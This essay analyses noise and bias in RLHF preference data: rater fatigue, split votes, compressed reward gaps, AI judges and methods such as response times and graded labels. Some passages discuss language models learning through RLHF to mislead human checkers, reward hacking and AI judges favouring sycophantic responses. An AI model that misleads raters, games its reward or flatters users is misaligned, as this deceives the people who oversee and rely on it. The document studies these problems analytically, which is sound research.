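If raters do tire, the effect depends on whether their labels become noisier or biased towards a particular kind of response. Suppose first that scale falls from 1 to 0.5 when raters tire. They still pick the better response more often than not, so with enough independent labels, the majority will favour it. But at a utility gap of 1, a label from a tired rater carries only about 30% as much information about the gap as one from a fresh rater, so the developer needs about three times as many labels to estimate the gap equally precisely.

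Now suppose that scale stays at 1, but the better response is shorter and leads by only 0.5 in utility, and tired raters add 1.5 to the utility of the longer response. Fresh raters pick the better response 62.2% of the time, and tired raters pick it 26.9% of the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, the better response gets an expected 44.6% of all labels. It then wins a majority of 100 labels about 12% of the time and a majority of 1,000 labels almost never, so collecting more labels makes a wrong majority more likely.

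A drift towards agreeable responses works the same way, because agreeableness, like length, is a property of the response. A drift towards the response shown first does not average out if one model's responses usually come first, but it acts like noise if the developer randomises the order.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' scores lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

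Random answers can shift the average rating on a bounded scale. Suppose careful raters give a prompt 80, while others answer at random 40% of the time, and the random answers average 50. The second group's average is 68, 12 points lower, although nobody has become more permissive. The shift is still harmful if the developer averages the scores, but it isn't evidence that the raters' values have drifted.

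### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and postpone practical advice. They present a plan for testing this but report no measured effect.

Their model of the labels is simple. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of preferring a response by δ, the overall probability is

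p = p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the probability without the change. With invented values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly gives it a lead of 0.12 instead of zero.

Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors. In another invented example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate, but the shift would have the same average size if the raters were independent.

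The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, in which workers view violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge having little direct evidence about preference rating. Only one of their five predictions directly concerns raters, namely that their preference for validating responses grows with exposure to violent and abusive material. Testing this requires data that companies hold privately.

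The planned pilot study would send 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model and measure the emotional style of the replies. This could show whether the measures are reliable, but because the study does not examine raters, it could not show whether tired or distressed raters caused any difference between the versions.

### What public data sets record

An outside researcher looking for fatigue would need to know who made each judgement, when, and in what order. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the more widely used preference data sets lack the repeated items or time data needed to check for it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available and rater IDs sometimes are, but records of breaks and time on task usually are not.

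Two releases from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous AI models, record the order of votes differently. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations with votes, each with a timestamp and an anonymised user ID, so a researcher can put each user's votes in order but cannot tell what the user did between them. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes, each with a session ID and its place in the session. Its list of key fields includes neither a user ID nor a timestamp. Each session is one continuous conversation. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes.

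Including later votes in the 2025 data changes the scores of several models, lowering those of Google's Gemini models and raising that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This apparent order effect coincides with a change in the task, because after each vote, the winning response becomes part of the conversation that the next two models must continue. Two Gemini models declined less from the first vote to the second when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The scores therefore reflect how well models continue each other's conversations, as well as any changes in the voters.

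### A collection design that could detect fatigue

A developer with its own raters could look for fatigue during normal work. It should show each rater the pairs in a different random order and randomise which response comes first. The paper *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that random order makes comparisons between types of response less sensitive to drift in a rater's overall standard.

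The software should log when each pair appears, when the rater answers and when she takes a break. Such logging added no cost per judgement in *PERSONAJUDGE*. An analyst can then let scale depend separately on minutes since the last break, judgements so far that day and total experience, which would be mixed together in a single count of position. Session lengths also need to vary at random, because if raters decide when to stop, those still working in the fourth hour may be the ones who don't tire.

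The developer can measure consistency by repeating pairs within the early part of the session and within the late part, with the same interval between showings so that memory has a similar effect in both. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* repeated 30 pairs for each annotator, at least ten pairs apart. At 25 seconds per pair, ten pairs take only about four minutes, so people may remember their answers.

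Suppose raters give the same answer twice with probability a₁ early and a₂ late. To detect the difference with 80% power in a test at the 5% level, the number of repeated pairs needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

For an initial scale of 1, the formula for repeated answers gives these numbers:

| Utility gap | Scale halves | Scale falls by a quarter |
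|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 95 | 380 |

The right-hand column is the more realistic target, since most changes in surveys were under 30%. With 30 repeated pairs per rater in each period, detecting a halved scale at a gap of 1 takes 22 raters. The study of paintings had 450 repeated pairs in total, enough to detect a large effect on clear comparisons but not on close ones. For very obvious pairs, with a gap of 8, the required number for a halved scale rises again to about 230, because even tired raters seldom get them wrong.

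These figures assume that the repeated pairs are independent. Lasting differences between raters matter less because each rater appears in both periods. But if some raters tire much more than others, the study needs more raters as well as more pairs.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that doesn't require showing the same pair twice. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. If the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, her three answers contradict each other 12.7% of the time at a scale of 1 and 20.8% at a scale of 0.5. Detecting that change takes about 330 sets of three in each period, or roughly 1,000 judgements, compared with 1,300 for 650 repeated pairs. But a rater may also contradict herself because she attends to different qualities in different pairs.

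Neither check detects a growing preference for long responses, but the developer can look for one in the ordinary labels by comparing how often raters choose the longer response early and late in a session. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% takes about 1,500 judgements in each period. The same comparison can detect a growing preference for first-shown or agreeable responses.

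## Hard prompts and what the reward model learns from them

Even rested raters disagree, and they disagree more about some prompts than others. An even split can mean that two responses are equally good, that raters can't tell which is better, or that they want different things. A reward model trained on the votes learns the same gap in reward between the two responses in each case, although the correct gap differs.

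### Three kinds of split vote

Raters shown the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with the responses "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" have no reason to prefer either, so if they must choose, about half will pick each. The reward model then learns a reward gap (the difference between the two scores) of zero, which is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a forced answer from an unsure rater may not reflect any preference.

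Given the prompt "Write a function that transfers money between two bank accounts", two programs may both work when a rater tries them, even though one loses money if two transfers happen at the same moment. Raters who miss the fault also split evenly, so the reward model again learns a gap of zero. The right gap is large, because no bank could use the faulty program. Long, technical or unverifiable answers often create this problem. In survey terms, this choice is difficult while the Canberra choice is close, and the votes alone don't show which is which.

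*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a third prompt, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Some people want the detail and others want a quick answer, and each may choose consistently. The correct difference in reward between the two responses is therefore positive for some users and negative for others.

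If one score has to serve everybody, the average gap is a reasonable target, but it may not be recoverable from the votes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the long response by 1 and 30% prefer the short one by 3. The short response is better by 0.2 on average, but the long one gets 52.6% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 0.10 higher. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement that comes from human or methodological error, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from raters' own beliefs and experiences.

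### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. For example, a prompt might describe a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let her switch. One response says that switching makes no difference because two doors are left. The other says, correctly, that switching wins two times out of three. Many people find the wrong answer more convincing. If 70% of raters choose it, the reward model scores it 0.85 higher than the correct answer, which should be well ahead.

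This is bias, not noise, since a low scale never moves the votes past 50%.

Training on such labels might teach a language model to be persuasive instead of correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's RLHF training and 65% afterwards. If every wrong answer had the same chance of acceptance, a majority vote would usually reject a wrong answer before the training and accept one afterwards.

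However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the rise from 41% to 65% is poor evidence of how strong that incentive is.

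A pilot study by Wen and colleagues shows how raters could make the same error. People who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on unusual ones would pass most of these checks, and adding raters who test the same way would not help.

### Compressed reward gaps

If raters have the same utilities but choose less consistently on some prompts, the reward model learns the wrong utility gaps between responses. Suppose the better response's utility is higher by 1 on both cooking and tax questions, but raters' scale is 1 on cooking questions, as standard training assumes, and 0.5 on tax questions. The reward model then learns a gap of 1 for cooking and 0.5 for tax, though it still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly.

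Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to find good ones. A correct ranking is enough if the developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, but not if the developer uses the size of the scores.

For example, a developer may compare two language models by their average reward. Model A beats model B by 1 on cooking questions and loses by 1.5 on tax questions. With equal numbers of each, B is better by 0.25 on average. But the reward model halves the gap on tax questions to 0.75, so A appears better by 0.125. Similarly, a developer who discards pairs with a small learned gap as uninformative will discard too many pairs from tax questions.

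### Effects on KL-regularised training

The size of the scores also matters when a developer trains a language model to earn a high reward. The developer usually penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old response probabilities. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

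π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the original probability of response y, π(y) is the new probability, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty (not the attribute weights, as in the survey models). Since r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. With the true gap, the odds in its favour become exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, and the trained model gives it 88% of the time. With the gap halved, the odds are exp(1), or 2.7 to 1, and the model gives it 73% of the time.

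The loss can be larger for a good answer that the model seldom gives, as may happen on a hard prompt. If such an answer starts with a probability of 1% and its reward is 3 higher than that of every other answer, training raises its probability to 80%. If the reward gap is halved, training raises it to only 17%.

If all gaps shrank by half, the developer could compensate by halving β. But no single β works when only some gaps shrink. Lowering β to 0.25 brings the better tax response back to 88%, but it also raises the better cooking response from 88% to 98%. On cooking questions, the language model then follows the reward model, including any mistakes in the reward, more closely than intended.

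All this assumes that the reward model can distinguish hard prompts from easy ones. The model has to predict scores for prompts it has never seen, so it doesn't fit each prompt separately. If tax questions look different from cooking questions, it can learn smaller score gaps for the tax questions. If hard and easy prompts look alike, it will learn intermediate gaps for both.

### Why raters disagree

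Zhang and colleagues examined two data sets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the pairs raters disagreed on and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
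|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. They classify at most a quarter of divided pairs as involving errors, which can be hard to spot or seem more serious to some raters than to others.

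The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. The percentages would be more informative if compared with the same figures for pairs on which raters agreed. The amount of disagreement doesn't settle the question either, because four raters with identical preferences who each picked the better response 88% of the time would still disagree on about 39% of pairs, the same share as in MultiPref.

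### Agreement by topic, domain and length

Comparing topics gives a more direct indication that the reliability of votes depends on the prompt. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI, with three experts for each pair. Agreement was higher on law and science than on daily life and the arts:

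| Topic | Kappa | Two experts agree | Scale × utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 1.77 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 1.70 |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 1.42 |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 1.36 |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The last two columns are calculated from kappa, assuming that the first and second reports win equally often. The last column also requires the assumptions that all experts have the same utilities and that every pair on a topic has the same utility gap.

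On those assumptions, the product of scale and gap is 23% lower for the arts than for law, a much smaller difference than the halving in the tax example. Taste seems to matter more here than technical difficulty, since the experts agreed most about the technical subjects, though raters without their training might not. The researchers had removed weak reports in advance, so the experts saw few easy pairs.

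In another data set, agreement between raters appears to vary little by domain. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of about 0.90 each for general questions, science and code, and 0.86 for languages other than English, but the researchers calculated these figures after filtering the data. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

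This filter would not remove a pair on which five people had answered at random. At least three of them must favour the same response, and their ratings are then at most two points apart. Random answers from five people per pair would produce a weighted kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 after such filtering. The published figures therefore reveal very little about which domains are hard. A comparison with the previous version of the data points the same way. Wang and colleagues give it a kappa of 0.88 after filtering, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 0.39 when they used every rating in a closely related set. (The two sets asked raters different questions, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.)

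There is little evidence on response length. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of the responses raters read. Raters who read less of a response did not disagree more. Long responses may still be hard to judge, because raters who all stop reading early can agree with each other and miss the same mistake.

### Estimated noise rates

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public data sets. They used Cleanlab, software that uses a trained model's predictions to flag labels that are probably wrong. It flagged 1–6% of labels in three data sets of ratings (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

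HH-RLHF and SHP are collections of comparisons, which probably explains much of the difference. Pan and colleagues model each response without the one it was compared against. Even if raters never made mistakes and responses were paired at random, those in the better half would lose a quarter of their comparisons on average, because some would be paired with even better responses. A method that models each response separately could treat those losses as errors.

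Pairs of similar responses can also look like noisily labelled ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that paired responses tend to be much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues calculate how such similarity affects labels, assuming that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. At a scale of 1, raters label 77.8% of pairs correctly if the standard deviation of quality is 2, but only 67.5% if it is 1. Halving the raters' scale instead would have the same effect.

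These noise rates also describe whole data sets, so they can't confirm Pan and colleagues' claim that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more errors, although the claim is likely true.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn smaller reward gaps where raters disagree. They used Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual label, and compared pairs on which raters strongly disagreed with pairs on which they agreed. The pair raters disagreed on had the smaller gap only 44% of the time in MultiPref and 49% in HelpSteer2, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

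So the reward models did not compress the gaps on divided pairs more than on others, probably because they could not predict from the text which pairs would divide people. A model may learn that most raters like detailed answers and then score the longer response much higher, even when raters are divided. The gap on a divided pair is then too large. These tests covered general conversation, where disagreement may be hard to predict. Compression is still more likely for prompts that are easy to recognise as hard, such as requests for long programs.

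### AI judges

Developers now get many of their labels from AI judges, which don't tire and can read long responses quickly. AI judges also make different kinds of errors from human raters. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, while people agreed on close to 80%. This doesn't show that the judges are right, because models with similar training may share the same biases.

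*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a bias toward sycophancy in AI judges, which preferred the more sycophantic response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A reward model trained on labels that favour flattery 80% of the time scores the flattering response 1.39 higher, whereas the human votes imply no difference.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could declare a tie, but it named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs, compared with 73% of pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to responses that asked what the user meant. If a judge always takes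 the same side, the reward model learns a large gap between two responses, whereas human disagreement would bring that gap closer to zero.

Some prompts that are hard for people are easier for AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes AI judges as more reliable than human raters on mathematics and code, because raters may not be experts in every kind of problem. On questions with objective answers, AI judges guided by human labels matched the researchers' carefully checked labels better than unaided people did.

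AI judges did worse on long research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, GPT-5 matched the majority of three experts on about 60% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 57%. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The paper treats the 71% agreement between two experts as a practical ceiling, but a majority of three is more reliable than a single expert. If the experts had the same preferences, 71% agreement would mean that each was right 83% of the time and the majority 92% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the majority on 92% of pairs. The scores are averages over all topics, so they don't show whether AI judges do worse on the prompts that people find hard.

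### Label-flipping experiments

Researchers have often tested how much noise a reward model can tolerate by deliberately corrupting its labels. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 30% of pairs. They found that the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy across four data sets and four base models, and described the data sets as "extremely noise invariant".

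This overstates the result, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means 63% accuracy, which loses about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% means 55% accuracy.

The same experiment shows the compression of reward gaps. As the share of flipped labels grew, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. If a response wins with probability P and a fraction q of labels is flipped, the reward model sees it win with probability

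P′ = q + (1 − 2q)·P

With 30% of labels flipped, a true reward gap of 1 appears as 0.37 and a gap of 3 as 0.76. The order of the responses stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so an accuracy test, which depends only on order, misses most of the distortion.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Average accuracy fell from 84% with clean labels to 80% with a quarter of them random and 76% with half. Replacing half the labels lowered accuracy more on reasoning questions (80% to 62%) than on ordinary chat (94% to 89%), although the noise was the same for all training prompts. But the reasoning scores are erratic, and were higher, at 72%, when three-quarters of the labels were random.

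Uniform random errors are a poor substitute for the mistakes people make on hard prompts. Suppose a quarter of all labels are flipped. If the flips are spread evenly across prompts, the better response still wins most of the votes wherever it won clearly before. If they all fall on the harder half of the prompts, half the labels there are flipped, so they carry no information about which response is better. Even Pan and colleagues, who stress that noise depends on the prompt, tested their method by flipping labels at fixed rates.

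Random flips also have no pattern, so a reward model can't learn a general rule from them. If raters keep choosing the confident wrong answer over the hesitant right one, the model can learn to reward confidence, and it will apply that rule to new prompts.

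## What a reward model can and cannot correct

If raters are noisier on hard prompts, a developer might give each prompt its own scale in the training loss to restore the reward gaps that the noise compresses. But the developer can't estimate those scales from preference labels alone. The labels can be used to estimate how scale differs between raters or between parts of a session, as long as the developer assigns prompts at random.

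### Why labels cannot reveal scale by prompt

Let r(x, y) be the utility of response y to prompt x, and μ(x) the raters' scale on that prompt. For any two responses,

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(μ(x)·[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

= σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where r*(x, y) = μ(x)·r(x, y)

Rewards r with scale μ(x) and rewards r* with a scale of 1 give every label the same probability, so they fit any data set equally well. For example, if raters pick the better of two answers to a tax question 62.2% of the time, the difference in reward could be 1 with a scale of 0.5, or 0.5 with a scale of 1.

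Collecting more labels for the same pair gives the developer a more precise estimate of the product of scale and gap, but doesn't let her separate the two. With 20 labels, she knows the vote share to within about 21 percentage points, and with 2,000 to within about 2.

A choice experiment avoids this problem because the analyst assumes that a minute of travel has the same weight in every task. A reward model takes the prompt as an input and may weight everything differently from one prompt to the next. Any method that lets scale vary by prompt, such as Khorasani and colleagues', therefore needs a further assumption or another source of information.

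Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model approaches the true rewards, up to an added constant, as the number of labels grows. But their proof assumes that errors have the same spread on every prompt. If the spread differs between prompts, the model should approach r* instead.

Assumptions about noise can change what researchers conclude. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a data set on risky choices that seemed to support alternatives to expected utility theory when the analysts assumed equal error variances. When the analysts allowed unequal variances, the alternatives did no better than expected utility theory.

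### Do shared features help?

A real network gives similar texts similar rewards, so it doesn't fit each prompt separately. This smoothness is not enough to identify scale, because scale may vary smoothly too. If raters are about equally noisy on all tax questions, r* is as smooth as r.

Shared features would help if their weights had to be the same on every prompt. Suppose a factual error changes the log-odds by 2 on cooking questions and 1 on tax questions, and a rude tone changes them by 1 and 0.5. If the developer assumed common weights, she could conclude that scale is half as high for tax. But she can't confirm from the labels that errors and rudeness each matter as much for tax as for cooking.

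Hard prompts probably also hide errors more than they hide rudeness. For tax prompts, the figures might then be 0.5 for an error and 1 for a rude tone, and no single scale would fit both. A reward model would learn that people hardly mind errors in tax advice, when they hadn't noticed them.

### Scale by session, rater and layout

Scale can be estimated for anything that varies while the prompts stay comparable. The developer lists such features in z (minutes since the last break, say, or the number of responses on the screen) and trains on

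−log σ(exp(γ'z)·[r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)])

This model is the heteroscedastic logit with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. It uses the same reward function r early and late in the session, so γ captures a general late shrinkage of the log-odds. The equal-shrinkage test still matters because tired raters might also start to prefer longer responses.

The loss changes how much each label counts. Suppose the current reward gap is 1 and a rater picks the worse response. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly this label changes the gap, is 0.73 at a scale of 1 but only 0.31 at a scale of 0.5. The slope is smaller at the lower scale because a surprising choice by a tired rater is weaker evidence that the gap is wrong.

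Weighting labels to account for fatigue has only a modest benefit if fatigue is the only problem. With random assignment, tired raters compress the gaps between responses in much the same way on all prompts, so the ranking stays the same. If the scale is 1 for half the labels and 0.5 for the other half, and the gap between two responses is 1, proper weighting helps identify the better response about as much as collecting 16% more labels would.

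When each pair has only one label, a large network can overfit by memorising the labels, which makes every rater look perfectly consistent. The developer should therefore estimate γ on pairs the network did not train on.

Estimating a separate scale for each rater needs more caution. In a model that assumes the same rewards for everybody, someone who consistently prefers short answers will disagree with the majority and look noisy. Giving her a low scale treats her taste as carelessness, and her preference will count for less in the reward model.

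### Response times

Most methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model. Evidence about two responses accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better one, at a speed v equal to the utility gap. The rater decides when the total reaches b or −b, so a higher boundary b means more caution. The model implies that

P(better response) = σ(2bv) and (average choice) / (average time) = v/b

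where a choice counts as +1 for the better response and −1 for the other. Choices reveal b times v and times reveal v divided by b, so together they give both. In the logit model's terms, scale is 2b.

That solves the problem if the evidence is equally noisy on every prompt. Here is an invented pair with v = 0.5 and b = 1, with time in minutes, and three ways in which it could become harder to call:

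| | Picks the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 73.1% | 55 seconds |
| The gap halves | 62.2% | 59 seconds |
| The rater is half as cautious | 62.2% | 15 seconds |
| The variance of the evidence doubles | 62.2% | 29 seconds |

A developer can't distinguish the last three rows using labels alone. She can with response times, but only if either caution (the boundary) or the noise in the evidence is the same on all prompts. Multiplying the gap, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise by the same number changes neither choices nor times, so if she lets all three vary, she still can't distinguish the rows.

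Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build the ratio of choice to time into a loss for reward models. If the boundary b is the same everywhere, the ratio gives the right relative gaps even when the evidence is noisier on some prompts, as in the last row, where the ratio is still 0.5. If raters are more cautious on some prompts, the learned gaps there are too small. The method estimates gaps and assumes a common boundary, so it doesn't measure difficulty.

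With 2,000 simulated pairs, the new loss cut the squared error of the rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest boundary tested and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. Sawarni and colleagues also used real images and prompts, but they simulated the choices and response times with the diffusion model that their method assumes. The results therefore show how much response times could help if that model were right.

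*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the boundary as well, and recovers the average preference of people with different tastes even if each person gives only one label. The method was tested on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between money today and a larger sum later. With 5,000 of those choices, the estimated weights on money and delay were less than 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6–7 degrees for an ordinary logit. The logit was therefore already close, and such choices take almost no reading.

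Echenique and colleagues' estimate of the boundary depends mainly on the fastest answers. If caution varies within a group, the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in that group, so a few raters who click without reading could ruin it. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as a type of task. This comes closest to estimating difficulty, although the boundary measures caution.

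With *in-context learning*, a model adapts to examples in its input without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can't always adapt to new people in this way from binary labels alone, but can if it also has response times. The proof assumes that the boundaries are ±½ for everyone, which sets the scale to 1.

Reading time is the main practical obstacle. If the original pair in the table also took a minute to read and the developer didn't subtract that minute, the estimated gap would fall by about half. Long responses would then seem closer in quality than they are. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for every pair, but reading time depends on the text.

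In the one test on real AI responses, response time performed poorly as a signal of preference strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, ranked comparisons by strength and trained the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. They used MultiPref, which has 227 crowdworkers and four labels per pair, and compared response times only within the same worker. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.

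Ranking pairs by agreement between raters worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is another form of the vote share, however. Kaufmann and colleagues' method makes better use of it, but cannot distinguish pairs that divide raters because the responses are close in quality from pairs that divide them because the responses are hard to compare. It reduces the gap between the two responses in both cases.

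### Graded preferences and ties

Suppose raters say "much better" whenever the difference they perceive, including error, exceeds 1.5 units of utility:

| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 1, scale 1 | 38% | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| Gap 0.5, scale 1 | 27% | 35% | 26% | 12% |
| Gap 1, scale 0.5 | 44% | 18% | 15% | 22% |

In each of the last two rows, 62.2% of raters prefer A. When the scale is low, raters disagree strongly, and two-thirds of the grades are "much better", compared with 39% when the gap is small. A developer could use this difference to estimate the scale for each prompt.

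The estimate depends on the cut-off being 1.5 on every prompt. A rater who knows a prompt is too hard for her will probably say "slightly better" more often. If her scale halves and her cut-off doubles, her grades match the second row exactly and no longer contain the information the estimate needs.

Ties have the same weakness. Raters would mark the two equally good answers about Canberra as a tie, but they would also mark two programs as a tie if they missed the fault in one of them.

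Afsharrad and colleagues fit the cut-offs together with the rewards, using one set of cut-offs and one scale for all prompts. Their method therefore uses the grades to estimate reward gaps, but does not estimate difficulty. They compared the main version of the method with two variants and with simpler ways of using grades, across two training sets, three base models and two benchmarks. The main version had the best average score in seven of the 12 comparisons.

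In one of those settings, the method made 282 errors where an ordinary reward model made 433. The average gap in favour of the wrong response also fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that its mistakes were less confident, because the two models' scores may not be on the same scale. The method penalises large cut-offs, which may have made all its scores smaller. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on errors by its typical gap.

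### Comparisons across prompts

Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, but they could also say whether a tax answer is better than a recipe. Suppose each prompt has a good response worth 1 and a poor one worth 0, and the scale parameter, which falls as error variance rises, is 1 for cooking and 0.5 for tax. Comparing a recipe with a tax answer combines the error from both subjects, so the scale for that comparison is about 0.63. Raters then prefer the good tax answer to the poor recipe 65% of the time, and the good recipe to the poor tax answer equally often. If both answers are poor, raters choose each one half the time.

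These shares show that the two gaps are equal, so the developer can attribute the lower agreement within tax to a lower scale. She has to assume that all comparisons between the two prompts have the same scale and, which is harder to accept, that "better" means the same thing for a recipe as for a tax answer.

Sun and colleagues give another reason to compare responses to different prompts, which is that they tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does between responses to the same prompt, Sun and colleagues' figures imply that the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Some of that gain is of little use, because knowing that recipes tend to be better than tax answers doesn't help a developer choose between two tax answers.

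### Experts and verified answers

A developer can also pay experts to relabel a random sample of pairs. If experts pick the better response 88.1% of the time in both cooking and tax, and are equally consistent in both, the typical gaps between responses must be equal. Ordinary raters' lower agreement on tax then reflects their scale, and the developer can correct for it. This works if experts and users want the same things from a response. A tax lawyer may value precision that most users would trade for a shorter answer.

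Rescaling can't correct the labels when raters don't notice a fault. If they choose the sound program and the faulty one equally often, the log-odds are zero, and dividing by any scale leaves them at zero. The experts' labels have to replace the original ones.

Where verified answers exist, they serve the same purpose with less effort. Tests can expose the faulty program, and a calculation can settle the game-show puzzle. If the developer assumes that the difference in value between a correct and a wrong answer is the same for every prompt, they can also use the rate at which raters choose correct answers to estimate how the raters' scale varies between prompts. But verification can't determine how much correctness should matter relative to clarity or tone, and many hard prompts have no answer to check.

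### Weighting uncertain pairs

Developers often give uncertain labels less weight, and it is easy to confuse this with correcting for scale. The two losses are

weighting: −w·log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

scaling: −log σ(μ·[r_preferred − r_rejected])

For the tax questions, where the log-odds are 0.5, the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of 0.5 whatever w is. The scaled loss is lowest at 0.5/μ, which gives the true gap of 1 if the developer has some way of knowing that μ is 0.5. A low weight matters only when the network can't fit all prompts at once, and the network then fits the hard ones less well.

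Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common uses of graded labels, none of which estimates difficulty. The first multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the stated strength of the preference. The second requires a larger reward gap for a stronger preference. The third treats the grade as a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better", so a unanimous grade leads to a reward gap of 2.94 or 0.62 regardless of the prompt's difficulty.

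The table of grades shows how little weighting can recover. If "much better" counts twice as much as "slightly better", the learned gap is 0.58 in the second row and 0.57 in the third, although the true gaps are 0.5 and 1. Kaufmann and colleagues also found little benefit from stated strength in their own method, where it added a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench 2.

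### Dropping hard examples

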